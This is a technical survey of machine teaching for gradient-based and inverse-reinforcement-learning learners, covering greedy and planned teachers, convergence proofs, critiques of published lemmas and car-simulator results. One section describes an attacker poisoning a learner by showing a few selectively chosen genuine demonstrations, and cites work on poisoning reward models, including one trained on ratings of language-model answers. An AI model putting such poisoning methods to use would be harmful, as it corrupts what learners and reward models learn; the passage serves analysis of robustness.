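A teacher who already knows the target weights can choose what the learner sees, so the lower bound for independent demonstrations does not apply.

A standard example is a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled "above" or "below". If the numbers are random, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reach an accuracy of ε. If it picks the numbers itself, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs ten examples to reach an accuracy of 0.001. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) explains that the learner cannot match the teacher by asking better questions because it does not know which way an answer will go, so each yes-or-no answer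 gives it at most one bit of information on average.

Two examples are enough only if the learner discards every threshold that contradicts them. A sequential learner instead takes one gradient step per example, so the teacher has to bring it to the target in many small steps.

### Choosing examples for a gradient learner

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied this problem for regression and classification. An example is an input x with a label y, and the learner predicts the label from w · x, where w is its weight vector. After each example it moves w by −ηg, where g is the gradient of its loss on that example. The squared distance to the target w* then becomes

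‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(w − w*) · g

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example and (w − w*) · g its usefulness. Their omniscient teacher knows w, w*, the loss and the step size, and picks the example that minimizes this expression. Larger steps give difficulty more weight, so the teacher favours easy examples. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the teacher chose clear digits first and harder ones later.

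How fast the learner converges depends on which examples the teacher may use. The most powerful teacher can create any input x up to some length R. The gradient of a linear model is a multiple of x, so the teacher can choose x along w − w* to move the learner's weights w straight towards the target w*. With the squared loss ½(w · x − y)² and correct labels, each example of length R multiplies the error by 1 − ηR². For η = 0.1 and R = 1, a tenfold reduction takes 22 examples, regardless of the number of weights.

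The general theorem requires each step to cover at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance without overshooting. Convergence is then linear, which Liu and colleagues call an exponential improvement over random examples. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) uses a slightly broader definition that allows the number of examples to be any polynomial in log(1/ε). The logistic and hinge losses used in classification also meet the theorem's requirement if w* has length at most one. For these losses, the teacher must shorten the inputs as the learner approaches the target, because a full-length input would push the learner past it.

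A teacher limited to combinations of inputs from a fixed pool does just as well if some combination equals the initial error w₀ − w*. If the teacher can rescale the pool's inputs but not combine them, the rate depends on what Liu and colleagues call the pool volume, which is in effect the cosine of the angle between the least favourable direction and the input nearest to it. With pool volume v, the strongest guarantee the theorem can give is that each example multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − v². If the pool consists of the coordinate axes in 100 dimensions, v is 0.1 and reducing the error tenfold can take 458 examples.

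In most of the experiments, the teacher picked examples from a pool without rescaling them, a setting that the theorem on exponential improvement does not cover. The omniscient teacher still beat random examples. It also beat random sampling from the examples it had selected, so the order of the examples mattered as well as their selection.

The teacher's advantage over random examples depends on noise. With the squared loss, correct labels and random inputs of length one, the squared error shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − (2η − η²)/d per example, where d is the number of weights, so convergence is linear even without a teacher. For d = 100 and η = 0.1, reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,400 random examples or 22 chosen by the teacher. The advantage becomes exponential when random examples are noisy, as single demonstrations usually are in MCE-IRL.

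The speed also depends on whether the teacher must give true labels. In regression, a teacher who may use any number as a label can reach w* with a single example, by exaggerating the label until the step is long enough. *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lets the teacher choose only the labels, with inputs drawn at random, and still proves exponential teachability.

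### The greedy choice is not always the fastest

A teacher who minimises the next distance may miss a shorter route that begins with a detour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher need not be optimal, and point out that a pool of n examples allows nᵀ sequences of length T. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, treated the whole sequence as a control problem, in which the learner's weights are the state and the examples are the controls. Their learner used the squared loss with two weights and a step size of 0.01, and both the inputs and the labels were bounded. The target was (1, 0):

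| Starting weights | Steps, greedy teacher | Steps, optimised sequence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 219 | 151 |
| (0, 2.5) | 241 | 153 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 310 | 259 |

The optimised sequences took 16% to 37% fewer steps. Lessard and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of small steps, at least one optimal path stays in a two-dimensional plane, so planning remains manageable even when the learner has many weights. Their proof applies only to the squared loss.

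### From examples to demonstrations

Kamalaruban and colleagues carried the greedy teacher over to MCE-IRL. Their sequential learner receives a demonstration ξ that starts in state s, and updates its weights by

λ ← λ − η(μ(π_λ, s) − μ(ξ))

Here μ(π_λ, s) is the expected feature sum of the learner's policy when it starts from s. If the new weight vector is longer than a bound z, the learner replaces it with the nearest vector of length at most z. Before the next demonstration arrives, the learner solves the soft Bellman equations exactly for the new weights.

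The teacher knows λ, the step size and the update rule. Writing g for the difference μ(π_λ, s) − μ(ξ), it chooses the starting state and the demonstration that minimise

η²‖g‖² − 2η(λ − λ*) · g

This is the rule of Liu and colleagues with a different gradient. But a teacher of regression can lengthen or shorten an input, whereas a demonstration has to be a trajectory that the target policy could produce from its starting state. If several trajectories are possible, the teacher may choose the most useful one, even if it is a lucky or unlucky one. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic target policy, each starting state has exactly one demonstration, so the teacher chooses only the starting state.

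The teacher also has to turn the target policy into target weights λ*. Kamalaruban and colleagues do this by generating demonstrations from the teacher's own policy and fitting weights to them by maximum likelihood. Their guarantee for this step needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. The learner never sees these, so they don't count towards the number needed for teaching.

The target policy is assumed to be optimal, so usually no finite weights match it exactly. The theorem requires only an approximate match, which the teacher can get for linear rewards by multiplying the true weights by a large number c. The resulting soft policy falls short of the optimal value by at most log(number of actions)/(c(1 − γ)), the most that entropy can contribute after dividing by c. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted shortfall of 0.05, c = 220 is enough. The target weights may therefore be far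 from those of a learner that starts at zero.

### When the weights converge

The convergence proof assumes that the available demonstrations are rich enough. At every step, some demonstration must give a gradient of the form

g = b(λ − λ*) − δ

with b between 0 and 1/η, and with δ no longer than a fixed bound Δ. The first part pushes the learner straight towards the target without overshooting, and δ is the deviation from that direction. Substituting this gradient into the update gives

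new λ − λ* = (1 − ηb)(λ − λ*) + ηδ

Let β be the smallest value of ηb over all steps. Each demonstration multiplies the old error by at most 1 − β and adds a remainder that depends on δ. Keeping the weights within the bound z cannot increase their distance to λ*, because λ* also lies within z. The greedy teacher's choice brings the weights at least as close to λ* as any demonstration that satisfies the condition would, so the same error bound applies.

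Kamalaruban and colleagues square the equation above before bounding it. After t demonstrations with a step size of at most η, their Lemma 1 bounds the error by

(1 − β)ᵗ · initial error + √(η(4(1 − β)z + 1)Δ)/β

To reach an accuracy of ε′, they make each of the two terms at most ε′/2. For the first term, the number of demonstrations has to be

log(2 · initial error/ε′) / log(1/(1 − β))

which grows like log(1/ε′) as long as β stays fixed. The second term requires

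Δ ≤ ε′²β² / (4η(4(1 − β)z + 1))

so the permitted deviation shrinks with the square of the desired accuracy. For ten times the accuracy in the weights, the demonstrations have to follow the ideal direction 100 times more closely.

The square comes from the proof technique. If we take lengths directly in the equation for the new error, the accumulated remainder is at most ηΔ/β, with no square root. A deviation of up to βε′/(2η) is then acceptable, and this limit shrinks only in proportion to ε′. Kamalaruban and colleagues do not state this version, but it follows from their assumptions in one line.

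### From weights to value

Lemma 2 turns accurate weights into a good policy. It assumes that moving the weights by a distance x changes the reward of any state-action pair by at most mx. If R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward, the values of the two soft policies differ by at most

R_max √(8mx/(1 − γ)⁵)

The proof first shows that a change of mx in the reward changes Q by at most D = mx/(1 − γ). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state is then at most D times their total variation distance, defined here as the sum of absolute differences in probability. Kamalaruban and colleagues replace that distance with 1, so the divergence is at most D, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by √(2D). Finally, differences between the policies accumulate over time, which contributes the remaining factors of 1/(1 − γ).

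With this definition, the distance can be as large as 2, so replacing it with 1 is not strictly valid. The lemma still holds, because the replacement is correct whenever D is below one half, and for larger D the stated bound exceeds the largest possible difference in value.

The replacement does make the bound much weaker than necessary. Write TV for the distance and KL for the divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives TV² ≤ 2KL, and the proof has already shown that KL ≤ D · TV. Together they give TV² ≤ 2D · TV, and therefore TV ≤ 2D. The bound on the difference in value becomes

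4mR_max x/(1 − γ)³

which is linear in the weight error x. This sharpening is also absent from the paper.

The main result, Theorem 1, combines the two lemmas. It assumes that the demonstrations are rich enough and that the teacher knows weights λ* whose soft policy has a value within ε/2 of the target policy's. The value of the learner's policy is then within ε of the target's after on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. *Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, proves a bound of order 1/ε² for random demonstrations. That bound applies to the loss at the averaged weights rather than to the value of the learner's policy.

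The conditions of Theorem 1 are severe. It requires a weight accuracy of

ε′ = (1 − γ)⁵ε²/(32mR_max²)

which is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and m = R_max = 1. The sharper version of Lemma 2 needs only (1 − γ)³ε/(8mR_max), or about 10⁻⁵. The following table also assumes that β = 0.1, η = 1 and z = 220, and that the learner starts at a distance of 220 from the target:

| Version of the proof | Weight accuracy needed | Permitted deviation Δ | Demonstrations |
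|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 244 |
| With both sharpenings | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 165 |

The number of demonstrations changes little because it depends only logarithmically on the accuracy. The permitted deviation rises by a factor of about 10¹⁶, to 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still very small for a teacher that must choose among real demonstrations.

### Where the richness condition fails

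In the one-state example, the demonstrator takes the first action 80% of the time and the target weight is 1.386. Suppose the learner starts at zero and takes steps of size 1, and each demonstration is a single action. A demonstration of the first action adds 1 − σ(λ) to the weight, and one of the second action subtracts σ(λ). The greedy teacher shows the first action four times:

| Demonstrations | Weight | Distance to target |
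|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.886 |
| 2 | 0.878 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 1.171 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| 5, if it shows the first action | 1.604 | 0.218 |
| 5, if it shows the second action | 0.604 | 0.782 |

Four demonstrations are few compared with what other methods need. Exact gradient descent with the same step size is still 0.029 from the target after 20 iterations, and it would take more than 15,000 random demonstrations to reach a standard error of 0.02. But a fifth demonstration of either kind leaves the learner at least 0.2 from the target, so the greedy teacher cannot do better than stopping after four.

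At the target, the richness condition requires a demonstration whose feature sum is within Δ of the learner's expected feature sum. Here the expected sum is 0.8, but a single action has a feature sum of 0 or 1, so Δ cannot be below 0.2. The same problem arises whenever no single trajectory has a feature sum equal to the expected one. The condition can fail near the target even if it holds farther away, where a demonstration only has to move the learner roughly in the right direction.

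Smaller steps can bring the learner closer to the target but take longer. With step size η, the greedy teacher needs about 4.4/η demonstrations to bring the learner near the target, and can then stop within 0.1η of it. A step size of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.01 after about 44 demonstrations, and a step size of 0.01 gives at most 0.001 after about 440. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε demonstrations, which is more than the theorem's log(1/ε) but far fewer than the 1/ε² needed with random demonstrations.

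Shrinking the learner's steps over time can restore linear convergence. If the learner halves its step after every five demonstrations, the teacher can keep the error below about half the current step, so the error is at most 0.001 after 50 demonstrations. This schedule would not work with random demonstrations, because the steps would soon be too small to correct the errors left by the first few.

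Averaging also helps. If the learner takes one step per batch of five choices, the teacher can show the first action four times and the second once. The first action's frequency in the batch is then exactly 0.8, so repeating the batch amounts to exact gradient descent, which converges linearly. In general, a batch of n choices can match a frequency only to within 1/(2n).

A single long demonstration already averages over many choices. If the agent in this example chooses repeatedly with a discount factor of at least 0.5, then for any number between 0 and 1, some infinite sequence of choices has that number as its discounted average. A teacher free to pick the sequence could therefore bring the learner from 1.171 exactly to the target with the fourth demonstration. This works only if the target policy varies its choices, because otherwise the teacher has no choice of sequence.

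### What planning ahead can do

Even with single actions and a fixed step size of 1, the failure near the target comes partly from the greedy rule. Consider a teacher that shows the second action once, the first action four times, the second action once more, and the first action three times. The weight goes through the values

−0.500, 0.122, 0.592, 0.948, 1.227, 0.454, 0.842, 1.143, 1.385

and ends 0.0012 from the target after nine demonstrations. The very first demonstration moves the learner away from the target, so the greedy teacher would never choose it.

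With a long enough plan, the teacher can bring the learner as close to the target as desired. Any weight between 0.4 and 1.8 can be reached from another weight in that range with a single demonstration. The teacher can therefore work backwards from the target to find a sequence of any length that would bring an imaginary learner, starting somewhere in that range, exactly to 1.386. The real learner starts at zero and sees the same demonstrations, each of which reduces the distance between the two learners by at least 12%. Since the imaginary learner ends at the target, the real learner's error after n demonstrations is at most 0.88ⁿ times the initial distance between them, which is log-linear convergence.

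The richness condition is thus sufficient for linear convergence but not necessary. This argument requires demonstrations that push the weight in both directions and a teacher who knows the learner's weight and step size exactly. It is unclear how often the same kind of plan is possible in larger problems.

### A target policy that never varies

The optimal policies that Kamalaruban and colleagues teach can leave the teacher with much less choice. Suppose the first action in the one-state example is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and the target policy always takes the first. The teacher then has only one demonstration to offer, so knowing the learner doesn't help. Each demonstration has the same effect as a step of exact gradient descent. With step size 1, the learner's policy is worth about 1/k less than the target policy after k steps.

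The number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε here, rather than log(1/ε) as in the theorem, because β, the fraction of the remaining distance that each step covers, shrinks with ε. As the policy approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks in proportion to ε, but the remaining distance in the weights does not. The theorem's count has log(1/(1 − β)) in its denominator, which is about β when β is small, so the count grows at least as fast as 1/ε. A larger step size would help, but the learner, not the teacher, sets it.

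### The car simulator

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the teacher in a simplified driving simulator. A car starts at the bottom left of a 20-cell lane and moves forward at every step, while the agent steers left, steers right or goes straight. The linear experiment has eight tasks with five randomly generated lanes each, for a total of 40 lanes and 800 states. The tasks range from an almost empty highway (T0) to lanes with other cars, stones, grass, pedestrians or a reserved carpool (HOV) section.

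The true reward is linear in eight features. The penalty is 10 for hitting a pedestrian, 5 for hitting a car, 1 for driving over a stone or in the HOV lane, and 0.5 for driving on grass. The reward also penalizes having a car or a pedestrian directly in front. The learner uses the same features and has already trained on tasks T0 to T3, so it can avoid cars and stones. It still has to learn to avoid grass (T4 to T6), keep its distance from pedestrians (T6) and stay out of the HOV lane (T7).

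Averaged over 10 runs, the omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights towards λ* fastest, random demonstrations were slowest, and a teacher with limited knowledge of the learner came in between. In T7, however, the learner's policy had a higher value with the limited-knowledge teacher than with the omniscient one. The omniscient teacher minimises the error in the weights, which isn't always the quickest way to improve performance on a particular task.

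These results support the greedy rule as a practical method, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The target policy follows one path in each lane, so the teacher has only about 40 demonstrations to choose from, and their gradients cannot point close to every direction in an eight-dimensional space. Much of the advantage may come from choosing relevant lanes. A random teacher shows T7 once in eight demonstrations, so a teacher who concentrates on T7 can give the learner eight times as many lessons about the HOV lane, which would be a constant-factor speed-up rather than an exponential one.

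The workshop paper used an earlier version of the simulator, with one lane per task and 30 runs. The omniscient teacher's advantage was larger on T7 than on T4. This fits this explanation, because grass appears in three of the eight tasks and the HOV lane in only one. The marked values on the plot of the weight error run from 0.65 to 0.25 over 200 demonstrations, so even the assisted learner was still far from an accuracy of 10⁻⁵. The experiment does not show whether convergence stays linear close to the target.

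In the same paper, when the learner had already mastered T0 to T5, the omniscient teacher began with T7 alone and later added T6. HOV cells make up half of T7, whereas pedestrians occupy only 10% of the cells in T6. The teacher thus started with the skill that each demonstration showed more often, although nobody had programmed a curriculum into it.

### The same speed helps an attacker

Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that fast teaching also implies a weakness, because an adversary can use a few well-chosen demonstrations to lead an MCE-IRL learner to the wrong weights. They call the learner brittle to adversarial attacks and leave designing a more robust version to future work.

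The attacker doesn't need to forge demonstrations. In the one-state example, the demonstrator takes the second action 20% of the time. If the attacker shows the learner three of those choices in a row and withholds all other demonstrations, a learner with step size 1 moves from the target weight to −0.542. It then takes the first action 37% of the time instead of 80%. Checking that each demonstration is authentic would not catch this. Smaller steps would limit the damage from three demonstrations, but they would also slow down a helpful teacher.

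*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for learners facing an attacker who adapts the data during training. One experiment trains a linear reward model by gradient descent on human ratings of how helpful a language model's answers are. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a reinforcement learning agent's rewards in MDPs with a linear structure. In some of these environments, a successful attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard algorithm with no special defences. In others, a much smaller budget is enough, so robustness depends on the environment as well as the learner.

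## Can a teacher do as well without knowing the learner's update rule?

The omniscient teacher needs to know the learner's weights, step size and update rule. Several teaching methods work without this knowledge, using only observations of the learner's behavior, as a driving instructor does when watching a student drive, or even less information.

### Choosing the whole set in advance

A teacher who fixes every demonstration before the learning starts needs no information about the learner. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, describe two such methods. The one by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) uses the fact that each demonstrated choice rules out some rewards. Suppose the target policy takes action a in state s, where it could have taken b. Let μ(s, a) and μ(s, b) be the expected feature sums after each action if the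 target policy takes over afterwards. The choice is optimal only if the reward weights w satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

which excludes half of all weight vectors. The teacher keeps adding the demonstration that leaves the smallest volume of possible weights.

Brown and Niekum (2019) improved on this with Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT). Some constraints follow from others. For example, w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0 together imply w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, so a demonstration that establishes only the last adds nothing to the other two. SCOT looks for the fewest demonstrations whose constraints leave exactly the weights under which the target policy is optimal. This is a set-cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so SCOT samples some demonstrations from each starting state and chooses greedily among them. In general, greedy set cover uses at most about 1 + ln n times as many sets as necessary, where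 n is the number of items to cover.

Both methods' guarantees assume a learner that infers everything the demonstrations imply, which a gradient learner doesn't do. Suppose the target policy in the one-state example always takes the first action. A single demonstration then implies that λ ≥ 0, and more demonstrations imply nothing further. But after that demonstration, a sequential learner that starts at zero with step size 1 takes the first action only 62% of the time, and it needs about 100 repetitions to reach 99%. Neither method specifies an order for the demonstrations, though Zayanov and colleagues note that order could matter for a learner that can't process the whole set at once.

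### Showing the largest gap in reward

The black-box teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues gives the learner tests. After every B demonstrations, it asks the learner to act k times from each starting state, and uses these runs to estimate how much reward the learner collects from each. It then chooses the starting state s and the demonstration ξ that maximise

| learner's average reward from s − reward of ξ |

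To do this, the teacher needs to know the true reward function but not the learner's weights or update rule. In the car simulator, Kamalaruban and colleagues set both B and k to 5. With 40 lanes, the learner therefore makes 200 test runs for every five demonstrations.

If the true reward is w* · φ, the reward gap equals |w* · g|, where g = μ(π_λ, s) − μ(ξ) is the gradient the learner would follow. The omniscient teacher judges a demonstration by its usefulness, (λ − λ*) · g, and by the length of g. When λ* is a large multiple of w* and the learner's weights are still small, the usefulness is nearly proportional to −w* · g, so the two teachers favor similar demonstrations. This similarity can disappear as λ approaches λ*.

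In the one-state example with a target policy that takes the first action 80% of the time, the black-box teacher fails. The reward gap is always larger for the action the learner takes less often, so the teacher pushes the learner towards choosing at random. With step size 1, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.29 and −0.29, far from the target of 1.386. This can't happen if the target policy is optimal and the environment is deterministic, because the learner then never collects more reward than the demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues teach optimal policies but do not prove that the black-box teacher converges even for these.

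Kamalaruban and colleagues found another kind of failure in their own experiments. They changed the reward for driving in the carpool (HOV) lane to 1 when no police are present and −5 when they are. A learner with a linear reward can't represent this exception. The gap in the lanes with police therefore never closed, and the black-box teacher kept showing those lanes even though the learner made no progress on them. Averaged over all tasks, the learner did worse with this teacher than with random demonstrations. When Kamalaruban and colleagues added a squared term to the learner's reward, the black-box teacher was again much faster than random demonstrations.

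### Comparing the two policies

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, replace the true reward with a comparison between the learner's policy and the target policy. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for a policy π as

Ψ(ξ) = 1 / (π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …)

A demonstration whose actions have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 has a difficulty of 1,000. The teacher shows the demonstration with the largest ratio of the learner's difficulty to the teacher's difficulty, which is the one that is most likely under the target policy relative to the learner's policy.

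In the one-state example at λ = 0, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the first action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the second. The ratio stays larger for the first action as long as the learner takes it less than 80% of the time. With step size 1, the teacher therefore shows the first action four times and brings the weight to 1.408, as the omniscient teacher does. The teacher without the update rule can also tell from the learner's policy that this is a good time to stop.

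If the target policy is deterministic, the teacher's difficulty is 1 for every demonstration, and the rule reduces to showing the demonstration the learner is least likely to produce.

### Why the ratio points towards the target

The rule works because a soft policy's probabilities contain information about its reward weights. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the soft values of the intermediate states cancel, as they did in the likelihood derivation, which leaves

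log π_λ(ξ) = λ · μ(ξ) − V_λ(s₀)

where V_λ(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state. Subtracting this from the same expression for the target weights gives the logarithm of the difficulty ratio:

log ratio = (λ* − λ) · μ(ξ) − [V_λ*(s₀) − V_λ(s₀)]

For demonstrations from the same starting state, the bracket is a constant. The usefulness (λ − λ*) · g also equals (λ* − λ) · μ(ξ) plus a constant, so the ratio ranks these demonstrations exactly by their usefulness. The teacher therefore doesn't need to know λ to find the demonstration that points most strongly towards λ*. Unlike the omniscient teacher, it can't account for the step's length.

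Yengera and colleagues state this result as a lemma for all demonstrations at once. They divide exp(λ · μ(ξ)) by a single normalising constant, which they treat as the same for every demonstration. But the right constant is exp(V_λ(s₀)), which depends on the starting state. Across starting states, the correct relation is

log ratio = usefulness − KL(s₀)

where KL(s₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's distribution over trajectories to the target policy's, for trajectories that start in s₀. The ratio therefore underrates the usefulness of a starting state most where the learner's behaviour is furthest from the target.

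Suppose the teacher can start a demonstration in either of two rooms. Room A has two buttons, with features 1 and 0. Room B has three, with features 1, 0.9 and 0.9. The target weight is 50, so the target policy almost always presses the button with feature 1. The learner's weight starts at zero, so the learner presses each button in a room with equal probability. The difficulty ratio measures how surprising a demonstration is to the learner. For the button with feature 1, it is 2 in room A and 2.96 in room B, where the learner has more alternatives. The teacher therefore chooses room B. With step size 1, that demonstration moves the learner's weight by 0.067, whereas one in room A would move it by 0.5.

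Discounting causes another mismatch, because the difficulty score counts all the actions in a demonstration equally, while MCE-IRL discounts the features of later steps. At γ = 0.9, the features at the tenth step have 39% of the weight of those at the first. The lemma as printed is therefore valid only when γ = 1. Multiplying the log ratio at step t by γᵗ before adding up the steps fixes this. The cancellation then works for any γ, and the ranking is again exact for a fixed starting state.

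Theorem 1 of Yengera and colleagues turns the lemma into a statement about progress. If the steps are small enough, the squared distance to the target falls in one step by about

2η(log ratio + K)

where K is the constant from their lemma. Progress is therefore faster for demonstrations that are easy for the teacher and hard for the learner. This helps to explain why the old advice to teach easy examples first and the opposite advice can both seem right, since "easy" may refer to either of them. With the correction above, the theorem holds for demonstrations from one starting state.

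If no demonstration has exactly the feature sum that the learner expects, both the richness condition and the condition on the step size fail near the target. The gradient's length then stays above a positive minimum while its usefulness goes to zero.

### The proof of linear convergence

According to Theorem 2, a teacher using the ratio rule can bring an MCE-IRL learner within ε of the target weights with on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. This would match the guarantee for the omniscient teacher, but the printed proof covers almost no learners.

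The proof assumes that the demonstration the teacher picks has a feature sum of the form

μ(ξ) = b(λ* − λ) + δ

Here δ has length at most Δ, and b lies between 0 and L/‖λ* − λ‖, where L is the greatest possible length of a feature sum. The richness condition of Kamalaruban and colleagues has the same form but applies to the gradient, which already includes the learner's own feature expectations. In the proof of Yengera and colleagues, those expectations are left over and become part of the error.

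Let β be the smallest value of ηb over all steps, η the largest step size and z the largest distance from the target during teaching. To keep the accumulated error below ε/2, the proof requires

η(Δ + L) ≤ ε²β² / (4(1 + 2(1 − β)z))

This makes the steps very short, while the definition of β requires every step to cover at least a fraction β of the remaining distance. The limit on b means that β is at most ηL/‖λ* − λ‖. Combining the two conditions gives

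‖λ* − λ‖ ≤ ηL/β ≤ ε²β/4

at every step, including the first. Since β is below 1, this distance is smaller than ε whenever ε is at most 4. The proof therefore applies only to learners that are already within the tolerance before the teaching begins. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the learner would have to start within 0.00025 of the target. Yengera and colleagues do not mention this restriction, but it follows directly from their two conditions.

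A weaker result is available for a fixed starting state. Suppose that at every step some demonstration meets the richness condition on the gradient without any deviation. The ratio rule picks a demonstration that is at least as useful as that one. If no gradient is longer than G, and β is again the smallest fraction of the distance that the ideal demonstration would cover, then

new distance² ≤ (1 − 2β) · old distance² + η²G²

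The distance therefore shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is about ηG/√(2β), after which the bound does not guarantee any further progress. The last term arises because the teacher does not know the step size. An omniscient teacher can reject a demonstration that would make the learner overshoot, but a teacher using the ratio rule picks the most useful demonstration regardless of how long the step is.

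In the one-state example, if a ratio teacher does not stop at 1.408, it shows the second action next, and the weight then keeps moving between about 0.6 and 1.6. With step size η, the learner stays within 0.8η of the target once it gets there.

Shrinking steps help here too. With the same halving schedule as before, the ratio teacher keeps the error below 0.8 times the current step, a bound of 0.0016 after 50 demonstrations. The error converges linearly, and the teacher doesn't have to know that the steps are shrinking. The conclusion of Theorem 2 can therefore hold in cases its proof does not cover.

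### Learners that copy actions

The rule also applies to behavioural cloning. Yengera and colleagues consider a cloning learner that does no planning and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ · φ(s, a)). In their Theorem 3, progress again increases with the learner's difficulty and decreases with the teacher's. The theorem relies on a first-order approximation, which they say makes a convergence result harder to obtain.

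For a cloning learner, the approximation omits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's policy to the target policy, summed over the states that the demonstration visits. The log ratio is exactly the usefulness minus this sum. Two demonstrations from the same starting state can visit different states, so omitting the sum can change their ranking. For an MCE-IRL learner in a deterministic environment, however, the omitted term depends only on the starting state.

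### Results in the car simulator

Yengera and colleagues tested the rule in the same car simulator, with the nonlinear HOV reward and a squared term in the learner's reward. The teacher picks a starting state and provides every demonstration that begins there. It scores each state by the average difficulty of those demonstrations.

In results averaged over 10 runs, the ratio rule brought an MCE-IRL learner to a high reward faster than the omniscient teacher did. It also consistently beat SCOT followed by random demonstrations, purely random demonstrations, and two simplified versions of the rule, one using only the teacher's difficulty and the other only the learner's. The black-box teacher did about as well as the ratio rule, but it needs the true reward function.

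A teacher with less information can outperform the omniscient teacher, which steers the learner towards one particular weight vector even though, with nonlinear rewards, others may be just as good and much closer to the learner's current weights.

In the earlier variant of the one-state example, where the first action has reward λ², the weights 1.177 and −1.177 are both perfect. If the omniscient teacher aims for 1.177 and the learner starts at −1 with step size 0.1, the teacher keeps showing the second action because those demonstrations move the weight upwards. The weight approaches zero, where the gradient vanishes, and the learner's probability of taking the first action falls from 73% to 50%. A teacher that uses the ratio rule observes that 73% is too low, shows the first action, and brings the learner close to −1.177.

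The teacher's choice of tasks also looks sensible, because it began with the skills the learner lacked. For a cloning learner that had already mastered T0 to T3, these were avoiding grass, avoiding pedestrians, and dealing with police in the HOV lane. When performance on an old task such as T1 got worse, the teacher returned to that task.

The rule needs the learner's policy in every state, which a real teacher would have to estimate from tests. Yengera and colleagues found that the teacher did nearly as well when it updated its knowledge of the policy once every 40 demonstrations. At some later stages it did slightly better than with constant updates, possibly because the greedy choice isn't always the best.

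These experiments measure the reward of the learner's policy, not how the error in the weights shrinks. The teacher also chooses among starting states, and in that case the ratio doesn't rank demonstrations exactly by usefulness. The evidence for the rule in this setting is therefore mainly empirical.

The same paper includes a version for a learner without a teacher. It replaces the teacher's difficulty with a hand-made formula for the task. In a grid with mud and bombs, for instance, the formula multiplies the number of goals by the number of optimal paths and divides by the best possible reward. A neural network that copied optimal paths on 6-by-6 grids learned faster with tasks in this order than with random tasks. Using only the learner's difficulty worked about as well, so the formula contributed little.

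### One test run per demonstration

Watching a human student drive every lane several times before each lesson would take too long. Zayanov and colleagues let the teacher observe only one run by the learner for each demonstration. The teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its weights, so it has to infer the learner's current policy from these few runs. In effect, the teacher also solves an IRL problem, with the learner as the demonstrator.

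Each round has three parts:

1. The teacher picks a starting state for the learner's run. It samples 5,000 possible reward vectors and weights them by how well they explain the runs so far, with older runs counting less. For each starting state, it then calculates how wrong its current estimate of the learner's policy might be, using the 95th percentile of the possible error in value. It tests the learner in the state where this figure is highest.
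2. It updates its estimate of the learner's reward weights with 100 steps of MCE-IRL, using only the latest run and starting from the previous estimate.
3. It applies the ratio rule to the estimated policy and shows the resulting demonstration.

Zayanov and colleagues tested this on 40 roads with a linear cloning learner that started from random weights. The table gives the average number of demonstrations, over 16 runs, before the learner's shortfall in value fell below each threshold:

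| Teacher | Shortfall of 2 | Shortfall of 1 | Shortfall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard inference methods, ratio rule | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Random tests, adapted inference, ratio rule | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Chosen tests, adapted inference, ratio rule | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Exact policy known, ratio rule | 5 | 11 | 27 |

With one run per demonstration, the full method needs about half as many demonstrations as a random teacher and about 1.7 times as many as a teacher who sees the exact policy. Choosing the tests carefully helps most at the beginning. By the last threshold, it saves only three demonstrations out of 49.

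The standard inference methods did worse than random teaching, which uses no estimate of the learner, because they assume that all of the learner's runs come from the same policy. The learner changes after every demonstration, so old runs reflect a policy it no longer has, and the teacher keeps correcting mistakes that the learner has stopped making.

The table also gives a rough idea of the speed of convergence. With linear convergence, each halving of the shortfall would take about the same number of demonstrations, but even the teacher who knows the exact policy needs six for the first halving and 16 for the second. The advantage over random teaching stays between three- and fourfold at all three thresholds, which looks more like a constant-factor gain than an exponential one. These numbers do not contradict Theorem 2, because it doesn't apply to a cloning learner. Zayanov and colleagues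 leave the convergence of their own method open.

### Ordering a fixed set without any contact

Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a teacher who has no contact with the learner during training, like the author of a textbook. The demonstrations are fixed, and only their order can vary.

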